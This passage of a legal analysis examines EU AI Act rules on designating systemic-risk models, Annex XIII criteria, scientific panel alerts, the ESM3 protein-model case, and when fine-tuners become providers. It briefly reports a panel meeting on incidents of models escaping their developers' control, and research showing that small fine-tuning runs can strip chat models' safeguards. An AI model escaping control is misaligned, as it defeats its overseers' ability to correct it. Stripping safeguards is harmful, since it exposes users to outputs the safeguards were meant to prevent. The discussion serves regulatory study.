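Competitors can also challenge a decision not to designate a rival's service. Opera, a Norwegian browser company, asked the General Court to annul the decision not to designate Microsoft's Edge browser, and lost in September 2026, according to Stanciuc's *Opera loses EU court fight to have Microsoft Edge labelled a gatekeeper* (2026). The judgment's keywords, reproduced in InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-357/24 (Opera Norway v Commission)* (2026), include admissibility, the Commission's duty to give reasons and errors of law, so the judges seem to have considered more than Opera's right to sue. An AI company would find it harder to bring such a case, because the Commission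 need not publish a decision that releases a competitor's model from the presumption.

The Commission can also designate a service that misses the thresholds, but it then has to establish the three requirements without the presumption. It did this in April 2024 with iPadOS, the iPad's operating system. iPadOS had eleven times the required number of business users but slightly too few end users, and the Commission expected the number of end users to grow. It also found that both groups were locked in. The investigation took almost eight months.

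In June 2026 the Commission preliminarily designated Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, the largest and second-largest in the EU, as gatekeepers, although neither met the thresholds, according to The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026). Two months earlier the Commission had finished a review of the law. Kirkwood (2026) reports in *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* that many respondents wanted the law to cover AI and cloud computing more fully, but that the Commission saw no need for substantial changes and did not add generative AI to the list of covered services.

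### Counting users and testing models

The wording, the burden on the company and the possibility of court review are much the same for AI models as for platforms, but the evidence is very different. A platform can count its users from its own records, using a method set out in an annex to the Digital Markets Act, and has three years of figures by the time it must notify the Commission. Companies do dispute who counts as a user, but those disputes concern past use.

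To rebut a presumption of dangerous capability, an AI provider has only forecasts before training and disputed tests afterwards. It also cannot rely on low usage, which helped Apple Maps avoid designation under the Digital Markets Act, because a little-used model can still be among the most capable.

Timing makes this difference worse. In Biondi's view, a platform must submit all its evidence with the notification. A company with years of user data can manage that. If the courts read Article 52 as strictly, an AI provider that notified early could not add test results from the finished model.

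A platform can also fall back below a threshold. In April 2025 the Commission withdrew the designation of Facebook Marketplace after Meta's measures against commercial sellers helped bring its business users below 10,000. Meta had requested the withdrawal more than a year earlier. Training compute only accumulates, so an AI provider can't lose its classification by falling below a compute threshold.

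Contesting a designation is also less of a burden for a platform than for an AI provider. A gatekeeper's duties begin six months after the Commission lists its service, so Apple had no gatekeeper duties for iMessage throughout the Commission's investigation. An AI provider has to comply while it waits for an answer. Even if the Commission were just as receptive to AI providers, fewer of them would have reason to contest a designation.

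## Commission designation of models below the compute threshold

Under Articles 51(1)(b) and 52(4) of the AI Act, the Commission may designate a general-purpose AI model below the compute threshold as presenting systemic risk if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to high-impact capabilities. It can act on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, a formal warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission used a similar power under the Digital Markets Act to designate iPadOS, which had too few end users to meet that Act's thresholds.

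A model trained with 10^25 FLOP or less triggers no presumption, so the Commission has to justify designating it. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, these individual decisions complement the compute threshold and rest on an overall assessment of the criteria listed in Annex XIII of the Act.

### Designation for failure to notify

Article 52(1) separately lets the Commission designate models whose providers should have notified it but did not. The Commission will mostly need this power for models above the threshold. The two powers differ in several ways that matter to providers.

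| | Failure to notify, Article 52(1) | Annex XIII, Article 52(4) |
|---|---|---|
| What the Commission must show | The model met the legal condition, for example more than 10^25 FLOP | Capabilities or impact equivalent to high-impact capabilities |
| When the obligations start | When the model met the condition | When the Commission informs the provider |
| Fine for not notifying | Possible | None |
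| Express right to ask for reassessment | No | Yes, after six months |

Suppose a model meets the condition on 1 March and the Commission designates it on 1 October. If the provider failed to notify the Commission, it has owed the systemic-risk obligations for seven months and has probably broken most of them. If the Commission relied on Annex XIII instead, the obligations start on 1 October with no transition period, although the provider gets some warning because the Commission has to hear it before deciding.

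The Digital Services Act, the EU's online safety law, gives companies more time to comply than the AI Act does. The Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under that law in August 2026, and OpenAI has until the end of December to meet the extra duties, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). The decision concerns a service with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU and does not classify any model under the AI Act.

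### The criteria in Annex XIII

The annex, which Prighter's *Annex XIII* and artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduce, has seven points.

| Point | What the Commission considers |
|---|---|
| (a) | Number of parameters |
| (b) | Quality or size of the training data, for example in tokens |
| (c) | Training compute in FLOP, or a combination of estimated cost, time and energy |
| (d) | Types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences, and the state of the art for each |
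| (e) | Benchmarks and evaluations, including range of tasks, ability to learn new ones, autonomy, scalability and access to tools |
| (f) | Reach in the EU market |
| (g) | Number of registered end-users |

Points (a) to (c) mostly measure size, so a model below the threshold will usually not stand out on them. But a small model trained on very well-chosen examples could score highly on point (b), which also covers data quality. Under point (c), the Commission can estimate training compute from the training budget or electricity use when it has no FLOP figure.

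Point (d) refers to state-of-the-art thresholds "for each modality", meaning each type of input or output. This suggests that the Commission should compare a video generator with other video generators rather than with the leading models of every kind. Point (d) concerns designation, but the same reasoning might apply when a company contests its classification under the compute presumption.

In an FAQ answer about AI agents, the European Commission writes that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive" in designation under point (e), though it calls its views on agents preliminary. Training compute captures neither factor well. Giving a finished model access to a web browser and a command line, for example, lets it do new things without adding to its training compute. But tools usually belong to the product around the model, and other companies can add them later, so a provider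 could object that the Commission had designated its model because of what a customer built with it. The best answer is that the customer could build it only because the model was good enough at using tools, which testers can measure.

Point (f) contains its own presumption that a model's reach gives it a high impact on the market if it has been available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. That is about one in 3,000 of the EU's more than 30 million businesses, so the model behind any popular coding assistant would probably qualify. The wording covers businesses that have access to the model, whether or not they use it. A provider could presumably try to rebut the presumption by showing that most of its accounts are dormant, although the annex sets out no procedure for doing so.

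This presumption establishes only point (f), not that the model is advanced or presents systemic risk, and the Commission still has to weigh the other criteria. Point (g) gives no figure. Both points count registered users, which makes them hard to apply to models that anyone can download without an account. An open model may have few registered users even if thousands of companies run it on their own computers.

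The Commission might be able to designate a model because of its wide use alone, since Article 51(1)(b) refers to capabilities "or an impact". A mediocre model that half of Europe's hospitals rely on could then qualify. This would help with the small models embedded in critical infrastructure that worried Hacker and colleagues. But the Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, which a mediocre model lacks, so the provider would have a good argument that the risk falls outside the definition and can't justify designation. No court has had to reconcile the two provisions.

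### Alerts from the scientific panel

The Commission appointed the scientific panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026 for renewable two-year terms, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Under Article 90, the panel can issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. The alert must identify the provider and give the relevant facts and the panel's reasons.

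*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the detailed procedure for alerts. A majority of all panel members must support an alert, so a full panel needs 31 votes. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to request information from the provider, evaluate the model or ask for corrective measures. If it does none of these, it must close the alert. The two weeks start only when the alert is complete, and the AI Office can delay the start by asking the panel for more information.

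An alert therefore doesn't oblige the Commission to designate a model. The Act allows designation after an alert, but the implementing regulation doesn't list it among the follow-up measures. The AI Office must give reasons when it refuses a panel request for information, although the regulation doesn't require reasons for closing an alert. The regulation also requires the Commission to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations but doesn't expressly mention alerts, so outsiders might not learn that the panel had warned about a model.

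The panel also depends on the AI Office for confidential evidence. If at least a third of the panel's members agree, the member leading a task can ask the Office to formally request information from a provider. The Office decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate. Without the Office's help, the panel has to rely on public tests and published papers. These are enough to assess a model that anyone can download, but not one that its developer offers only through an online service.

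The panel has started with companies whose leading models need no designation. On 9 October it held a special meeting about incidents in which models had escaped their developers' control. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. At its second regular meeting, on 23 November, it discussed the scope of its first work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. As of 4 December 2026, no qualified alert or designation appeared to be public.

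### Contesting a designation

Article 52(4) does not say who bears the burden of persuasion, but it contains no presumption about the model as a whole. The Commission can designate a model only if it concludes that the model is equivalent, and it can't properly conclude that if the evidence is evenly balanced. The provider still has good reason to submit its own evidence, since the decision will affect it.

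The Commission's main difficulty may be getting evidence. Providers' technical documentation covers many of the Annex XIII criteria, but the exemption for open-source models may leave the Commission with the least documentation on small open models, which are among the most likely candidates for designation.

Article 52(5) lets the provider of a designated model ask the Commission for reassessment starting six months after the designation. The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation decision". The Commission must take the request into account, but it "may" decide to reassess, so it can decline. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

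This procedure suits a model that has changed or fallen behind since its designation. A competitor's stronger release, or the loss of most of the model's business users, would be a new reason. The procedure works poorly for a mistaken designation. If the Commission relied on a benchmark score from a different version of the model, the mistake already existed on the day of the decision, so it hasn't "arisen since". A fresh test of the unchanged model is harder to classify, because it gives a new result about an ability the model already had.

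A provider should challenge a mistake of that kind in court, because the deadline for doing so passes before it can ask for reassessment. If the Commission informs it of the designation on 1 March, the two-month period for an annulment action ends on 1 May, plus the short standard extension, but the provider cannot request reassessment until 1 September. If it waits until then and repeats its old objections, a refusal will probably count as merely confirming the first decision, and EU courts generally don't let companies challenge such decisions.

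The judges assess the designation on the facts as they stood when the Commission adopted it, so a competitor's later release won't help the provider in court. They leave the Commission discretion on technical questions, but the Court of Justice held in *Commission v Tetra Laval*, a 2005 merger case, that judges must still check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, and whether it can support the Commission's conclusions. A designation with no evidence behind it should therefore be annulled.

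### The argument for designating ESM3

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public argument for using the Commission's designation power. ESM3 is a family of models that design proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. The family has versions with 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download the smallest, while the developer, EvolutionaryScale, offers the others only through an online service with safety filters.

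Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They judge that ESM3 could make four of these steps easier: designing the agent, building it, learning from tests and turning it into a weapon. They conclude that the AI Act does not currently regulate the model meaningfully and list designation as one of four remedies.

#### Whether ESM3 is general-purpose

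Only a general-purpose model can be classed as having systemic risk. ESM3 does not handle human language, so it does not meet the Commission's indicative criterion for general-purpose models, whatever its training compute.

Qureshi and colleagues reply that ESM3 can generate sequences, predict structures, annotate functions and design proteins step by step, which could count as a wide range of distinct tasks. They add that even its smallest version exceeds the billion-parameter mark in recital 98. The guidelines' exception for models that miss the criterion leaves some room for this view. But if variety within one field were enough, a weather model that forecasts rain, wind and storm tracks would seem to qualify too, and the Commission has excluded it.

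The paper's best textual evidence is that Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, which suggests that lawmakers had biological risks in mind. This evidence is less decisive than it looks because the annex applies to models that are already general-purpose, and a language model that also reads and writes DNA sequences would fit the wording.

There is also a problem with the compute figure. Qureshi and colleagues give 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for the smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion training tokens. The approximation 6 × P × D gives a very different result:

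6 × 1.4 × 10^9 × 7.71 × 10^11 ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

The small model would have needed about 165 passes through its training data to reach the paper's figure. By the same calculation, the 98-billion-parameter version uses 4.5 × 10^23 per pass and would need a little over two. The figure therefore probably belongs to the largest version, and the downloadable one is probably well below even the 10^23 line. This weakens the claim that every version exceeds that line by an order of magnitude. It also means that the version with the most compute has filters and restricted access, while the smallest is the easiest to misuse.

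#### Whether it matches the most advanced models

If ESM3 were general-purpose, the Commission would have to show that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Point (d) of Annex XIII would help, because it allows a comparison with other protein models, and Qureshi and colleagues consider ESM3 to be at the frontier of these. However, their main evidence is a study first released in 2024, and the standard rises as better models appear, so the Commission would need a current comparison.

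The evidence on risk is thinner. The researchers acknowledge that their ratings of the seven steps are subjective and untested. They also report that others in the field think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk. They argue that easing several steps at once can matter even if no single step decides the outcome. In a simplified example, if an attack requires seven independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success, it succeeds 0.8% of the time. If a model raises the chance to 60% for four of the steps, the success rate about doubles, to 1.6%. The logic is sound, but the result depends entirely on the probabilities, which nobody has measured for ESM3.

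The Commission probably could not defend a designation on this evidence alone. It could use the paper as a reason to investigate, and the scientific panel is well placed to help, since its members include Cassidy Nelson, a biosecurity researcher whose earlier work on attack chains the paper builds on.

Qureshi and colleagues regard designation as the easiest short-term remedy but would prefer to combine it with revised guidelines. The revision should come first because EU courts expect the Commission to follow its published guidelines or justify departing from them. Designating a protein model while the guidelines still suggest it does not qualify would invite a lawsuit. Qureshi and colleagues also propose amending the Act to allow designation of models that are not general-purpose, or using other laws such as export controls on goods with civilian and military uses. An amendment would solve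 the problem most cleanly but would take the longest.

Even a successful designation would have limited effect on the downloadable version. The provider would have to assess and mitigate the model's risks, but it couldn't recall the copies people already have.

### An efficient language model below the threshold

A chatbot model that matches its rivals with less compute is an easier case, because nobody would dispute that it is general-purpose. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (February 2025) listed OpenAI's o1 among the flagship models above 10^25 FLOP.

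DeepSeek had released R1 a month earlier and reported that it performed about as well as o1 on mathematics and coding tests. R1 builds on DeepSeek-V3, which uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token and which the company trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives

6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

or a third of the threshold. If post-training took about a fifth of R1's total, as Erben and colleagues estimated, the whole model used roughly 4 × 10^24.

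DeepSeek released R1 before the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied, and R1 is no longer among the most advanced models. If the Commission had been able to designate it in early 2025, the company could now make a strong request for reassessment, because its competitors' progress has "arisen since" the designation. Current examples are harder to identify because few leading developers publish enough to calculate their training compute. Estimates from benchmark scores infer compute from performance, so they are least reliable for unusually efficient models.

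The burden of proof can produce the odd result that two models with the same test scores have different obligations. In the earlier example, a company trained a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and its mixed test scores made it as likely as not to fall short of the frontier. The company had to persuade the Commission, so the model stayed in the class. If the company had trained an equally capable model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the burden would have been on the Commission, and the model would have stayed out. This difference is defensible if extra compute tends to bring abilities that the tests miss, but that argument is becoming less convincing as the link between compute and capability weakens.

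Under the European Commission's guidelines, systemic-risk obligations apply as soon as a model has high-impact capabilities, even without a designation, but for now only compute triggers the duty to notify. Read literally, this means a provider that knows its efficient model matches frontier models could owe those obligations without having to report the model to anyone.

The Commission might then try to designate the model under Article 52(1), which would date the obligations back to the day the model first matched the frontier. If it also fined the provider for not notifying, the fine would be hard to defend, because the provider had followed the Commission's own guidelines. Designation under Annex XIII would avoid this dispute, since the obligations would start only when the Commission informed the provider. But an efficient model could then be on the market for months before anyone outside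 the company had to examine its risks.

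## When fine-tuners and other modifiers inherit the presumption

A company can end up with a systemic-risk model by taking a model that another developer has released and training it further on its own data, usually for a small fraction of the original cost. According to Recital 97 of the AI Act, such fine-tuning can turn an existing model into a new one, but the Act does not specify when the company becomes the new model's provider.

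For high-risk AI systems, Article 25 expressly makes a company a provider if it substantially modifies the system. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) explains that lawyers have to infer a similar rule for general-purpose models from recital 97 and the Act's definition of a provider. The paper leaves open how large a change has to be, but the Commission's guidelines set a numerical threshold.

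### The one-third rule

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a downstream modifier (anyone other than the original provider or those acting on its behalf) becomes a provider only if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

Training a dense language model takes about 6 × P × D FLOP, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning does not change P, so a modifier exceeds the one-third threshold when it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. A model with 100 billion parameters and 50 trillion training tokens took about 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, or about 17 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning it on 10 billion tokens takes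 about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, a five-thousandth of the original compute. In its FAQ, the European Commission accordingly expects modifiers to become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines* (2025) proposed fixed thresholds instead. A modifier would have become a provider by using about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, whatever the size of the original model. Fine-tuning a model with one billion parameters would have reached that threshold after 500 billion tokens, and fine-tuning one with 100 billion parameters after only 5 billion. The Commission justifies the relative threshold on grounds of equal treatment, since training on the same amount of new data takes more compute for a larger model.

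That reasoning works less well for the largest models. A third of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3 is about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, so a company could modify Grok-3 using fifteen times the compute that triggers the presumption for a new model and still not be a provider. Under the draft's threshold for modifying systemic-risk models, about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the company would have become a provider at a fiftieth of that compute.

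### When the original figure is unknown

Many developers do not publish their training compute. If the modifier can't be expected to know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the guidelines replace that figure with the relevant legal threshold, which is 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

| Original model | Line for the modification |
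|---|---|
| Known, 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Known, 9 × 10^24 FLOP | 3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Unknown, systemic-risk | About 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Unknown, any other | About 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |

Modifiers are usually worse off if they don't know how much compute was used to train the original model. If the original took 3 × 10^25 FLOP but its developer kept that secret, the threshold falls to a third of its proper level. If the undisclosed figure was 9 × 10^24, the threshold falls to about a ninetieth. Modifiers therefore have good reason to try to estimate the original's training compute.

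A modifier without an estimate also has to know whether the original model is in the systemic-risk class, because the two fallback thresholds differ by a factor of a hundred. The modifier could check the Commission's list of systemic-risk models if it were public.

*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law firm commentary on Technology's Legal Edge, points to a different uncertainty, because the Commission assesses significant changes case by case. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* treats significant change as the core test and the one-third compute threshold as a rule of thumb, while the FAQ presents the threshold almost as the test itself. A company that makes a small but dangerous change might therefore be a provider on CMS's reading but not on the FAQ's.

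### What the modifier inherits

If the original model is in the systemic-risk class and the modifier becomes a provider, the European Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities. The modifier must then notify the Commission and may contest the classification as any other notifying provider can.

A modifier decides for itself, without needing approval, whether it is a provider. But once it is the provider of a modified systemic-risk model, only the Commission can release the model from that class.

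The Act contains no inherited presumption, but this usually makes no difference. A provider that starts from an existing model's weights must count the compute used to train that model as well as its own. If the original exceeded 10^25 FLOP, so does the modified model, and the presumption in Article 51(2) applies directly. Inheritance matters when the Commission has designated an original model that is below the threshold. Suppose it designates a model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP and another company modifies it with 1.5 × 10^24. The total is well under 10^25, so the presumption rests only on the guidelines, which do not bind the company. The Commission would be safer designating the modified model separately.

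Modifiers may find it hard to rebut the presumption because they may know little about the original model's training data or early test results, although they can test a finished model instead of relying on forecasts. The original may also have fallen behind newer models, which helps the modifier because the Commission compares capabilities at the time of notification. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, reject this standard and argue that a model should not leave the class just because better ones have appeared, since its risks are unchanged. If a court agreed, modifiers of older models would lose their best argument.

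The scope of modifiers' duties is also less clear in the final guidelines than in the draft. For ordinary general-purpose models, a modifier has to document only its own changes and new training data. For systemic-risk models, the AI Office had proposed that modifiers assess and mitigate the risks of the whole modified model anew. The final guidelines omit that wording but still require modifiers to meet the systemic-risk obligations, and Orrick summarises modifiers' obligations as limited to the modification. That limit makes sense for paperwork but little sense for safety testing, because testers can only evaluate the resulting model.

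### A model that nobody has to report

Suppose one company releases a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and a second company trains it further with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP, above the systemic-risk threshold. But the second company's compute is below the threshold of one third of the original, which is 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Under the guidelines' annex, the 9 × 10^24 FLOP used to produce the original weights would count toward the modified model's total. But only providers have to notify, and the second company is not a provider under the one-third criterion. The first company does not have to count work it neither did nor commissioned, so on the Commission's reading neither company has to notify.

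A smaller total can produce the opposite result. If the original took 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the modification 3 × 10^24, the second company exceeds its threshold of about 2.7 × 10^24 and becomes the provider. It must count the combined 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and notify the Commission.

For a single modification, this gap affects only originals between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, because

C + C/3 > 10^25 only if C > 7.5 × 10^24

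where C is the original's training compute. The largest total that can slip through is about 1.33 × 10^25. A chain of modifiers could go further. If a third company added another 2.5 × 10^24 to the model in the example, the total would be 1.4 × 10^25, and its share would again be below a third, whether the comparison is with the first model or the second.

To address this problem, the AI Office's draft guidelines would have presumed that a modifier was the provider of a systemic-risk model if the original model was outside that class, the combined training compute exceeded 10^25 FLOP, and the modifier knew or could reasonably be expected to know the original model's compute. The AI Office reasoned, sensibly, that the original provider would not have assessed systemic risk, so nobody would have examined the combined model. The final guidelines omit the rule.

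The Commission could still find that the smaller modification changed the model significantly, because the one-third threshold is only indicative. The second company would then be the provider of a model above 10^25 FLOP. A court could also hold that a company is a provider if it develops a modified model and markets it under its own name, regardless of the guidelines' criterion. But fining a company for relying on that criterion would be difficult to justify.

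### The original provider's own later versions

If the first company had done the extra training itself, it would have had to notify the Commission, because a provider's own later training is part of the same model's lifecycle. The one-third threshold does not apply to that training. Orrick notes that this includes fine-tuning for specialised uses, which never creates a new model when the original provider does it.

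The AI Office's draft had treated some of these versions as distinct models. It would have presumed that an update using more than about 3 × 10^24 FLOP changed systemic risk significantly, and required the provider to carry out a separate risk assessment. The final approach replaces separate assessments with continuous ones, including thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. This avoids arguments over version numbers, but it also means that a major update to a model already in the class does not by itself require a new notification.

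Continuity also affects deadlines. The European Commission applies the August 2027 deadline for older models to those models "throughout their entire lifecycle", so a version released in 2026 but built on a 2024 pre-training run seems to get the later deadline. A downstream company that modified the same model enough to cross the one-third threshold in 2026 would have created a new model and would apparently get no extra time.

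Some developers let customers fine-tune a model through an online service without giving them the weights. In these cases, the Commission decides case by case whether the developer or the customer is the modifier, and suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor. If the developer is the modifier, the customer does not become a provider however much training it orders, and the compute presumably counts toward the developer's total.

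### Distilled and open-weight models

Distillation can pass on a large model's abilities without modifying its weights. If a company uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train a new model on the outputs of a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, it is the provider of a model well below the threshold, and the one-third rule does not apply.

Hacker and Holweg would extend inheritance to distillation. They propose that a model distilled from one above a threshold should be presumed to have that model's capabilities unless evidence shows otherwise. The presumption would depend on the model's origin instead of its compute. It would cover small models that learned a great deal from large ones, but also weak models that learned little, and the providers of those weak models would have to prove the models lack the capabilities. Regulators would also need to know which models' outputs a developer had used, which is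 harder to check than a compute figure.

A provider that distils its own model may be in a different position from a competitor that distils that model. The Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make one model hard to separate from the next, so it reads "model" broadly. A provider's small, fast version could therefore share the lifecycle and class of its large one, though the guidelines don't settle this.

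Open-weight models are the easiest to modify independently because anyone can download and run them. The one-third calculation is also easier for these models if the developer publishes the number of parameters and training tokens. But their providers can't supervise what others do with them.

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) lists duties that lawmakers could place on the original developer instead. It might have to prevent fine-tuning that exceeds a certain compute level or degrades safeguards, or refuse access to a company with a record of unlawful modifications. These duties suit a developer that offers fine-tuning through its own service, but they are much harder to combine with open release. The guidelines reserve the Act's open-source exemptions for licences that let anyone modify the model without restrictions, although they allow proportionate safety terms on its use.

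### Whether compute predicts the change in risk

The Commission justifies the one-third line by saying it expects a modification of that size to change the model significantly, and to change its systemic risk in ways the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen. This implies that the original provider can foresee the effects of smaller modifications and include them in its own risk assessment.

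In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a 2025 study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues considered whether a provider could calculate in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning might change a model's behaviour. They knew of no technique for doing this and doubted that anyone would develop one soon. The result depends on the new data, which the original provider hasn't seen.

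Research since 2023, including work by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, has found that small amounts of further training can weaken the safeguards of chat models, sometimes when the person doing it has no such aim. This training used negligible compute compared with the original training. The AI Office assumed in its draft that no downstream modification in 2025 significantly changed systemic risk, which is hard to reconcile with these findings if safeguards count in assessing a model's risk.

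It is debatable whether modifications that weaken safeguards should count, since the Commission gives safeguards no weight when it classifies a model. On that logic, weakening them does not change the classification, and the original provider should already have planned for it. But the original provider's duties do not oblige the modifier to test the modified model or report incidents. Hacker and Holweg use the example of an organisation that fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech to show that modifiers must be able to become providers, because otherwise nobody would owe the safety duties for the resulting chatbot. The one-third threshold largely brings this problem back, since training a model to be hateful takes far less than a third of its original compute.

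Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour in ways that have little to do with attackers. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) includes an example report on a fine-tuned model whose rate of recommending urgent care fell from 29.0% to 10.8%. A hospital would want to know about that change regardless of how much compute the fine-tuning used.

The one-third criterion may miss large gains in capability. Erben and colleagues estimated that post-training took about a fifth of DeepSeek-R1's total training compute, or a quarter as much as the training before it. If that is right, another company could have done the same post-training on DeepSeek's base model and produced one of the leading reasoning models of early 2025 without becoming a provider under the criterion.

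A company could also inherit the presumption without making a model riskier. It might use more than a third of the original compute to teach the model several small languages or remove its knowledge of dangerous biology, which might leave the risk unchanged or lower. The company could at least contest the classification, but no one can contest the treatment of a modification that falls below the threshold.

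### Tests based on behaviour, consequences or purpose

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose measuring the change directly and using compute only as a cheaper stand-in. One method scores both models in four cognitive domains and adds up the differences:

d = |C₁ − C₁′| + |C₂ − C₂′| + |C₃ − C₃′| + |C₄ − C₄′|

where C is the original's score in each domain and C′ is the modified model's. Suppose the original scores 4 in every domain on some scale. A modification that raises every score by half a point gives d = 2, and so does one that raises a single score by two points. The researchers prefer this measure partly because successive changes in the same direction add up, which would help with chains of modifiers.

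Their other method compares the two models' answers to multiple-choice questions one by one and corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two independent models that each get 80% of four-option questions right would agree on about 65% of them. If an original model and its modified version both score 80% and agree on 95% of the questions, κ is about 0.86, where 1 means identical choices. This method can detect narrow changes, for example in answers about computer security, but the result depends heavily on which questions the testers choose. The researchers favour the capability scores for deciding whether a general-purpose model is new.

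A model that has lost its refusals but gained no ability would get d = 0. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a model's propensities, and hence its risk, can change while its capabilities stay the same, and they leave measuring such changes to future work. They also regard the threshold for either method as a policy choice and do not set one. Compute is more practical for a small company, which can calculate it without testing two models.

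Hacker and Holweg combine the approaches in a test that keeps a compute threshold but adds consequence scanning, in which the modifier asks whether its changes introduce or amplify risks. The original provider would test the base model in general settings, and the modifier would test its version in the setting where it will be used. Keeping a copy of the base model would help investigators trace a harmful output to the base model or the modification. They also want a database of models and modifications. Consequence scanning would catch the hate-speech chatbot if its maker did it honestly, but the makers of deliberately harmful models are the least likely to do so.

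EU product law also considers purpose. Under the Blue Guide, the Commission's general guidance on product rules, a product may count as new after important changes "aiming to modify its original performance, purpose or type". The rule for high-risk AI systems similarly depends on whether an unforeseen change affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A test of this kind would cover a company that deliberately strips a model's safeguards, however little compute it uses, but not one that weakens them by accident. General-purpose models also have no single intended purpose to compare with, and CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) warns that purpose is harder to discern for general-purpose systems and for agentic ones, which carry out tasks with some independence.

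A workable compromise would keep the one-third threshold for full provider status and add a lighter duty for anyone who releases a systemic-risk model modified below that threshold. They would have to run a short test of whether the safeguards still work and report the result. This would address weakened safeguards, the best-documented effect of small modifications, without making every fine-tuner a provider.

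### Derivative models in American law

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* points out that Executive Order 14110 did not specify whether fine-tuning counted toward its reporting threshold. California's legislators dealt with the question in two ways.

SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. A model fine-tuned below those thresholds would have been a "covered model derivative", and the original developer would have had to take reasonable care that neither its own model nor its derivatives caused critical harm. The bill would have left few modified models without a responsible developer, but it would also have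 made developers of open-weight models answer for changes they could not control, which was one of opponents' main objections.

California's SB 53, adopted in 2025, counts the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications toward its threshold of 10^26 operations, similar to the summation rule that the Commission dropped. But the law's definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that the person itself has used. A company that adds 2 × 10^25 operations to someone else's model trained with 9 × 10^25 therefore creates a frontier model without clearly becoming a frontier developer.

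The table applies the three sets of rules to a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and shows who would be responsible for a version that another company fine-tuned.

| Fine-tuning compute | EU guidelines | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^25 | Original provider, for foreseeable changes | Original developer | Probably nobody |
| 4 × 10^25 | Original provider, for foreseeable changes | Fine-tuner | Probably nobody |
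| 6 × 10^25 | Fine-tuner, with the inherited presumption | Fine-tuner | Probably nobody |

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a new transparency report when it deploys a "substantially modified version" of its own frontier model, but sets no compute threshold for what counts as substantial. A modifier in the EU can argue that its particular model lacks the capabilities the rule presumes, but neither California text would have let a fine-tuner above the fine-tuning threshold do so.

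## The self-assessed exit from high-risk status under Article 6(3)

The AI Act's other presumption is based on what an AI system is for, regardless of how much compute its developer used. A system is the finished product people use, such as a hiring tool, and may contain one or more models. Under Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III. The list covers particular uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections.

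Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. Article 6(3) exempts a provider from these duties if its system poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider assesses this itself, whereas a provider that contests a systemic-risk classification must convince the Commission.

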